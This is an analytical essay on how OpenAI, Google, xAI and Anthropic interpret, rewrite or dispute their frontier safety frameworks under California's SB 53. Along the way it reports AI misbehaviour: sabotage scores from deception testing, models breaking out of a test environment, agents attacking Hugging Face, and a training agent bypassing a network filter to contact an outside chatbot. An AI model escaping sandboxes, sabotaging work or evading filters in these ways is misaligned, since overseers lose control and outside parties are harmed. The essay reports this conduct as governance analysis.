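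OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of autonomy and no threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Other results in the system card were mixed. In simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular gave it a different set of multi-stage attacks, it solved none.

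Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's defence is partly such an argument. However, Apollo's tasks were short, and it had told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo found that the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted.

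OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so as a precaution it assumed that the model had it. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on the lack of evidence to assume that the model lacked it. OpenAI could answer that the model had crossed its cyber thresholds, whereas no threshold for autonomy existed. But OpenAI was responsible for setting that threshold, and a company that benefits from the lack of a test has less reason to build one quickly.

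OpenAI made one statement in the system card that clearly went against its interest. It conceded that its monitoring of employees' use of Codex, which took place only after the fact, did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a report on the safeguards for internal use. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. This fairly summarises the passage on monitoring, but OpenAI never conceded that the standard applied.

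OpenAI's explanation of what it intended the rule to mean is awkwardly timed because the company published it alongside the release that depended on it. A drafting note from April 2025 that mentioned the autonomy condition would be much better evidence. Under SB 53, the company could have changed the rule before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than a plan of the company's choice, which it may change as needed but not break or lie about. OpenAI owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if its note changed the rule, but not if the note only explained it.

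OpenAI raised the problem itself in the document it published on the day of the release, so it probably expected someone to compare the system card with the framework. This is fair evidence of an audience that could penalise the company. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted the norm, since a company worried only about a fine would have written much the same note. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would not confirm or deny any investigation.

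### Deep Think and the earlier evaluations

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. Gallagher reports that the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

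The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run more safety evaluations and that these showed the update to be "safe to launch". The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

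In its first answer, Google accepted the duty to evaluate but treated this update as outside it, which makes the answer an exception defence. But the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance improved, and an update could improve performance greatly without replacing the underlying model. Even if Google was right about which model Deep Think ran on, it still had to explain why the gain was not material.

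The gap between the two scores exaggerates the gain from the update. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% without the longer reasoning, so some of the difference comes from Deep Think mode itself and would have appeared with the earlier version too. Solving puzzles is also only loosely related to helping someone attack a power grid. A fairer comparison would test the old and new versions of Deep Think on the dangerous capabilities that Google's framework covers.

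The second answer is compatible with the first, since a company can run tests it thinks are unnecessary. It is also harder to check. If Google had published the additional evaluations, outsiders could have seen which model it tested and when. Without them, outsiders have only Google's claim that the model was "safe to launch", which nearly any developer would make about a model it had just launched.

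The inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro is plausible but indirect, because two releases a week apart may share an underlying model or Google may have finished them separately. The difference matters legally in California, where a developer must publish its report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. On the Midas Project's account, the report came a week late. Google's account would leave a dispute over whether the modification was substantial, which the statute does not define.

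### An honesty threshold for chatbots

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule with a number in it. According to Gallagher, its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version of August 2025 came six months after the deadline xAI had set itself, and it barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it has reason to believe are false when a prompt pushes it to.

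One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI defended the release by arguing that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

OpenAI wrote that tests based on conversation did not reflect the real risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for coding. This argument has some merit, since a programmer who wants a function that sorts a list seldom asks for the model's opinion, and such tests may measure little that matters to her. OpenAI nonetheless ran the tests and reported the results, and it did not claim that they were irrelevant to whether it could release the model.

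Honesty also matters in coding, because a busy programmer may not check a coding agent's report of which files it changed and whether the tests passed. Gallagher writes that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts with some independence than when it only chats. If so, xAI exempted the kind of model for which the threshold was most useful.

If a developer can exempt any model by calling it a coding model, the developer decides which models the threshold applies to. xAI could have kept the exception narrow by stating in advance which models counted as coding models and what test they had to pass instead.

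xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives it an "honesty rate" of 49% and places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% was the share of lies. A result so close to the limit is weak evidence that xAI tuned the model to pass, because some model has to land there by chance. It does show a problem with the rule. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the result by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a measured 49% is compatible with a true rate above 50%. A developer that wanted to be reasonably sure of staying under 50% would have to aim for about 47% or less.

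xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 four months before SB 53 took effect, so no regulator could have fined it under that law. It gave a reason anyway. It may have cared about its own rule, or it may have expected customers and journalists to notice a model so far over a limit that was one week old.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, summarised it as a commitment to assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken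 SB 53 at least three times. If a court counted each release as one violation, the penalty could not exceed $3 million.

OpenAI had promised less than that summary suggests. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for manipulation and called most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, which does not commit it to publishing the tiers.

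For cyber offence, readers can work out the missing tier from OpenAI's other framework, the Preparedness Framework. The second cyber tier repeats most of that framework's definition of High capability, and the third repeats its definition of Critical. OpenAI published a Critical rating for Astra, so Astra belongs in the third tier. The biological tiers match the older ratings in the same way. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had said that OpenAI would continue to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model, and by Forlini's account the company did so for these models.

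Loss of control cannot be translated in this way, because the Preparedness Framework rates a model's ability to speed up AI research but not its ability to deceive its developer or evade monitoring, both of which the new tiers cover. Here the Midas Project has a better argument under the statute than under the framework. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework, and catastrophic risk includes a model evading control. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss of control. If it did this for Astra, it owed the public a summary of the result, whether or not it assigned a tier. Otherwise, it should explain why its framework allowed it to skip the estimate.

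OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI thereby denied the breach without citing the sentence that excuses the omission, so it is unclear whether it thought the tiers were impracticable, considered the older ratings a sufficient substitute, or had reported on loss of control elsewhere.

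OpenAI could have used the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" to give a more specific answer. Perhaps its lawyers wanted to keep every argument available in case of a lawsuit. Two months after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment, the company may also have been reluctant to point out publicly how little it had promised about loss of control.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

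OpenAI now has a detailed framework that it describes as its own approach and a second one that it wrote for regulators. Anthropic made the same division earlier, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, because it defines risk tiers without tying specific safeguards to them.

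Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, saying that developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. A public compliance document that describes how the company assesses risks but commits it to few particular responses is consistent with both statements.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document, it explained that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In the new framework, OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

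These reasons have some merit. A company that is still learning how to test for deception may want to write down an ambitious plan without risking a fine each time the plan proves unworkable. If the law punished every failed experiment, developers would publish fewer of them. The definitions also differ, and the binding document is broader in two respects. It covers harm starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

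The Frontier Governance Framework imposes weaker obligations on OpenAI than the Preparedness Framework does. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and applies its process to internal use "in some cases". OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides which levels are acceptable.

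In February, Nolan reported that the Preparedness Framework's commitments were legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has named the newer document as its framework under California law. The disputed table is no longer in the document that the Attorney General would enforce, so OpenAI did not need to win the argument about it. A critic bringing the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint against a model released after May would struggle to find a sentence in the enforceable text that OpenAI had clearly broken.

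SB 53 partly covers the voluntary documents, because it bans misleading statements by developers about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. On that wording, OpenAI could drop a safeguard that only the Preparedness Framework requires without breaking its legal framework. But if it then wrote in a system card that the safeguard was in place, it could face a penalty for the false statement.

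### Whether legal force makes promises vaguer

Developers can avoid a penalty for breaking promises either by keeping their promises or by making promises that are hard to break. A hypothetical example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose half of all developers would keep a promise such as "we will not release a model that lies in more than half of its test answers" and half would break it when it became expensive. Each developer publishes either this promise or a vague one about "appropriate" measures.

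| | Keepers who publish the specific promise | Breakers who publish it | Share of all developers who publish it | Probability that a developer who publishes it is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Penalty | 50% | 10% | 30% | about 0.83 |

With the penalty in force, a specific promise is better evidence that the developer will keep it, but fewer developers make one. Half of the honest developers switch to vague wording too, because they worry about an unforeseen case or a hostile reading. Someone who reads only the remaining specific promises will conclude that the law made statements more reliable and miss that it made the frameworks vaguer overall.

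Whether real developers respond like this depends on how much they fear the penalty. A $1 million fine seems too small to explain much caution at a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion according to Gallagher. The European fines are a more likely cause, as is the prospect of a court finding that the company broke its own safety rules. OpenAI wrote its second framework for both jurisdictions, so a reader cannot tell from the wording alone which one its lawyers had in mind.

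Developers also weaken rules that no law enforces. xAI began with placeholders in early 2025, and Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy in February 2026, although it had already given regulators a different document. Competition could therefore have made frameworks vaguer even without SB 53. The use of two documents is better evidence of the law's effect, because the same company wrote both and chose looser wording for the enforceable one.

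Legal enforcement affects what developers report about past tests more than what they promise about future ones. A developer can avoid promising a particular test, but once it has assessed a catastrophic risk under its framework, California requires it to publish a summary of the results. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reported that testers it had recruited found six complete ways around one of its cyber safeguards, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found another after about ten hours of work. A company that feared being charged with misleading the public would have reason to include such results. Researchers could test whether the law made the difference by checking whether OpenAI was less frank in its 2025 system cards.

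Gallagher and other critics do not want the companies to write the rules. She points to financial accounting, where a separate body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers have the deepest expertise but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's openness arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards.

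Ball's argument is strongest for things that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as long-range autonomy. An official definition written in 2025 might well have been wrong by 2026. But if someone else had written the rule, OpenAI would have lost its best argument about its table, which was that it could explain what the rule was intended to mean because it had written it. OpenAI could still have argued that the text was unclear, but someone outside the company would then have had to decide.

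In each of these disputes, the developer accepted that some rule applied. Critics could later use some of these concessions against the company more effectively than others.

| Case | The developer's answer | Kind of defence | What it concedes | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | The rule applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy | Reinterpretation, with a factual claim about the model | A model with both capabilities needs misalignment safeguards, and after-the-fact monitoring is not adequate | How anyone would establish long-range autonomy |
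| Deep Think (Google) | Earlier evaluations applied, and Google later ran more | Exception, then a claim to have done enough | A released model needs safety evaluations that apply to it | What counts as a material increase in performance |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | The honesty threshold does not cover a coding model | Exception | The threshold applies to models built for general use | Which models count as coding models |
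| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI is confident that it complied | Denial of the breach | SB 53 applies to the company | Whether OpenAI assessed loss of control, and where it reported the result |

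## AI developers' reasons for changing their rules and for holding models back

A developer whose own rule conflicts with its plans can argue about what the rule means, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, or rewrite the rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its rule in February 2026, dropping a commitment to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back and said safety was the reason.

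### The policy before February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, consisted mainly of conditional commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. This meant making the model hard to misuse, even for persistent attackers, and protecting its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from most thieves.

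If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would replace a released model with a weaker one or delete the weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

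At its higher thresholds, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research, but it had not yet worked out most of the details.

Anthropic could also change the policy. The chief executive and the employee responsible for it would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the directors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

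### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| If a model can | Version 2.2 required | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: advice for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that small groups will not become much more dangerous |
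| Help expert teams make far deadlier weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and policy advice to governments | Safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against thieves backed by states | Security research, full records of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, published reports | A strong argument covering states, malicious staff and the models themselves |

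Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about those it had not yet built. It moved security against state-backed thieves into its advice for the industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which covered models that could do the whole job of a junior researcher. This removed its promise to explain how it had reduced the risks from such a model to acceptable levels.

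In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that also covers some models that only its staff use. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, and both depend on its competitors. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back its own models until it can do the same. The second condition is hard to meet. If five competitors each have an independent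 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five can is about 33%.

### The argument from competitors

The new policy's main reason is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers held back, but none gains by doing so alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

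Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if all developers race and 2% if they all wait for better safeguards. If Anthropic waits alone, the chance might rise to 11%, for the reason it gives, or fall to 9%, if rivals feel less hurried or governments take the pause as a sign that the danger is real. Anthropic's argument works only if the chance would rise, and nobody can measure whether it would. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, expects a rise. He thinks that in the current political climate a company that paused alone would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

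A developer that cared only about revenue could make the same argument, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Statements by current and former staff are better evidence. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Although he had no reason to flatter Anthropic, he wrote that its people believed nobody else would act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing less responsible companies. The belief therefore seems sincere, though it is not the only motive.

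Anthropic had also written down a version of this reason before acting on it. According to Williams and Freund, its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception into the footnote about rivals. That version dates from October 2024, 16 months before the rewrite.

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer produced a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's footnote did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than a rival, and the company could invoke it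 on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

OpenAI's minimum level of safeguards could still fall over time. Suppose it requires ten safeguards and a rival releases a comparable model with four. OpenAI could drop to five if it judged that doing so added little risk. If a second rival then released a comparable model with two, OpenAI could drop to three on the same condition.

Under an exception like OpenAI's, the full requirements apply until the company shows that a rival has undercut them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with a lower level of protection and adds more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models. When the evidence about rivals is poor, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic doesn't have to add any.

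### Pressure on the test results

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the higher requirements. Karnofsky wrote that he already knew about the political climate and had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly because he thought the old policy had design flaws. He acknowledged that colleagues gave different accounts of what had changed, but believed that both his account and the company's were honest. Both could be, since a board can approve a policy without its members agreeing on why.

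One flaw Karnofsky described affects how far outsiders can trust Anthropic's earlier findings. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in that. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he wrote that he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

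The admission deserves more weight than the denial. Anthropic gains nothing from casting doubt on its own safety findings, although Karnofsky gains an argument for the new policy. We would expect the denial from him whether or not it was true. He was close to the decisions, but people can sincerely misjudge how much pressure affected them, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study misjudged how much the stockings' position affected their choices.

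Invented figures can illustrate how much the pressure could matter. If assessors under no pressure clear 90% of models below a threshold and 10% of those above it, and a model is equally likely to be on either side, a cleared model has a 90% chance of being below the threshold. If pressure leads assessors to clear 95% of the models below the threshold and 40% of those above it, that chance falls to about 70%. A finding that a model has crossed the threshold becomes slightly stronger evidence, because assessors reported it despite the pressure not to.

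Findings can also lean one way even when each is reasonable. Suppose assessors face five borderline cases in which a fair-minded expert could decide either way, and they reach the convenient answer, clearing the model, in all five. Each decision is defensible, but if each were a coin toss, all five would clear the model only about 3% of the time.

Outsiders should discount some findings more than others. The pressure Karnofsky described concerned the higher thresholds, where the consequences would have been severe. At the lower biological threshold, Anthropic made the less convenient decision, though the safeguards it required were manageable. It applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

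Other developers presumably feel the same pressure when a finding would trigger burdensome duties. OpenAI, for example, avoided having to report on its safeguards against misalignment by concluding that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports because admitting a high risk no longer obliges it to stop. But customers, investors and regulators will still react to such an admission. A better check would be to give the old test results to outside experts without telling them the consequences of placing a model above or below a threshold. If they placed more models above the thresholds than Anthropic did, that would suggest the pressure to avoid stopping had affected its judgement.

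### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. The first commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter also said that the employees had dismissed the commenter's warning that security against state-backed hackers was out of reach. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to stop even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

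Version 3.0 was formally an amendment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had said who must approve a revision. It had also promised to publish any change before it took effect, but it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which is a small lapse at most. Following the procedure doesn't fully answer the complaint, though. Suppose a paint-maker promises her customers that she will treat her solvent, but her terms of business let her directors withdraw the promise. If they withdraw it, she has kept to her terms, but a customer still has a grievance if her salesman told him the promise was firm.

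Anthropic did not invoke the exception in its footnote, and by its own account it could not have, because it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule before the rule became burdensome. Karnofsky defended the timing by arguing that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other developers.

Anthropic repudiated its promise to stop alone. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think such unilateral commitments had ever been a good idea. But the company still recommends strict safeguards for all developers, and says it will match competitors that adopt them. Its stated preference for following the rule if enough others do is close to the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm.

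The episode also suggests that Anthropic would follow the old norm only if doing so was not too expensive. Anthropic reported that it had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the highest standard of security was "currently not possible". But the old policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not meet the standard, and pausing was possible, though very expensive.

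Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually stopped, or kept it and later used the footnote, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own rules without disclosing more in return, and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

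Their preference for honesty is convincing if Anthropic would never have paused. But even a promise that a company will probably break can restrain the company, because breaking it would attract attention. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would have paused rather than face headlines about a broken promise. Anthropic gave up that chance when it dropped the promise, and readers have to decide whether the Risk Reports make up for the loss.

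Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who disputed OpenAI's reading of its table, included version 3.0 in a list of conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made. These included supporting SB 53, filtering biological content aggressively, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic had also fought the US government over restrictions on military use of its models. Mowshowitz accepted that these were large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence that Anthropic accepts a safety norm, though they still count against the view that it abandons safety whenever safety requires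 a sacrifice.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI's stated reason was that it needed better safeguards before continuing.

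OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and the company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race and probably reduced its sales. The damage was limited because OpenAI gave up only an upgrade, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

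A company with no interest in safety norms might have done the same, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and few businesses would pay for one that ignores its instructions. Commercial caution alone could explain the restraint, as it could for the arms exporter whose buyer was running out of money. It would be stronger evidence of a safety norm if OpenAI held back a model that obeyed its customers perfectly but could help a few of them do great harm.

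Publicity was another possible motive. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings, and pointed to the midterm elections and the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the training pause in response, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI was thus already using the pause as evidence of good character, but this does not show that it paused for that purpose.

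Skilled staff can punish their own company for violating a norm by resigning, talking to journalists or reporting the violation to the state. If OpenAI shelved the model because its researchers objected, the researchers were enforcing a norm, whatever the directors privately thought of it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his reason as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

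According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead and about 12% of a 12-month lead.

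METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The six-week pause affected only one stage of one model's training. Even if all of Anthropic's work had stopped for those six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

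Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* puts its value at the time of the sale at about $1.5 trillion, so the rise was worth more than $200 billion. Other news may have moved the price that day, and Amodei could not have been sure how investors would react. Still, a sacrifice is weak evidence that a company acted on principle if investors reward the company for it.

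Several other motives could explain the delay. Better security keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but it also protects trade secrets from competitors, and Anthropic said it was moving research into secure environments partly for that purpose. Making models behave as intended also helps to sell them. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that training would otherwise have started in November. It announced the reason for the delay only at the end of that month, so the project could simply have been running late.

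Publishing a schedule in advance would have removed that last doubt. Transferring staff is harder to fake, because the more than 100 people involved know whether they changed jobs, and many of their colleagues would notice if they had not.

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. The delay doesn't refute him, because six weeks may not be significant in his sense and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. That makes it better evidence of an accepted norm than obedience to a fixed rule would have been, but only slightly, since critics had been demanding a slowdown for months.

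### Calls for a law that binds everyone

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic cannot safely stop alone, it should want a law that makes everyone stop together. In March, they thought the company's lobbying lagged behind its own reasoning. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that governments should regulate the most advanced models and that independent experts should test them before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's representatives said they had discussed a pause with other developers, and that the industry would need independent auditors if the government did not act.

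Supporting a law that is unlikely to pass costs a company little. If a strict law would cost a company $10 billion, and the company's support raises the chance of the law passing by one percentage point, the expected cost of that support is $100 million. A very large company might be willing to spend that on its reputation. President Trump had called talk of AI's danger to humanity a hoax, so neither company had much reason to expect strict rules soon.

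The details of a proposed law reveal more than the call for one. In September, a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to a few congressional offices reached the press. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could, with an independent evaluator's support, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill would override state laws without putting a very strong federal standard in their place. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and would revise the wording.

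Amodei asked for more in his November essay. According to Mathur, he wanted regulators to be able to block a model's release, its training, and its use inside a company. He also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Cimino had said some ideas about slowing development were too new to put into a bill. If so, Anthropic's next draft will show whether it wants Congress to adopt them.

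Both companies could also gain from regulation. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and a single federal law might replace stricter state ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as the use of AI in war. The proposals may still be good, but the parts that would restrain Anthropic more than its rivals are the most useful for judging its motives. A limit on recursive self-improvement might be one of them.

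### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short protest called the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI, including concentrated power and a loss of human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

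Some of the letter's signatories want AI development to slow down, while others want it to go faster. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), they included two Nobel laureates, a co-founder of the rival xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of rapid AI progress. A shared ideology is therefore unlikely to explain the protest, though some signatories may have had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Exame also notes that the letter criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

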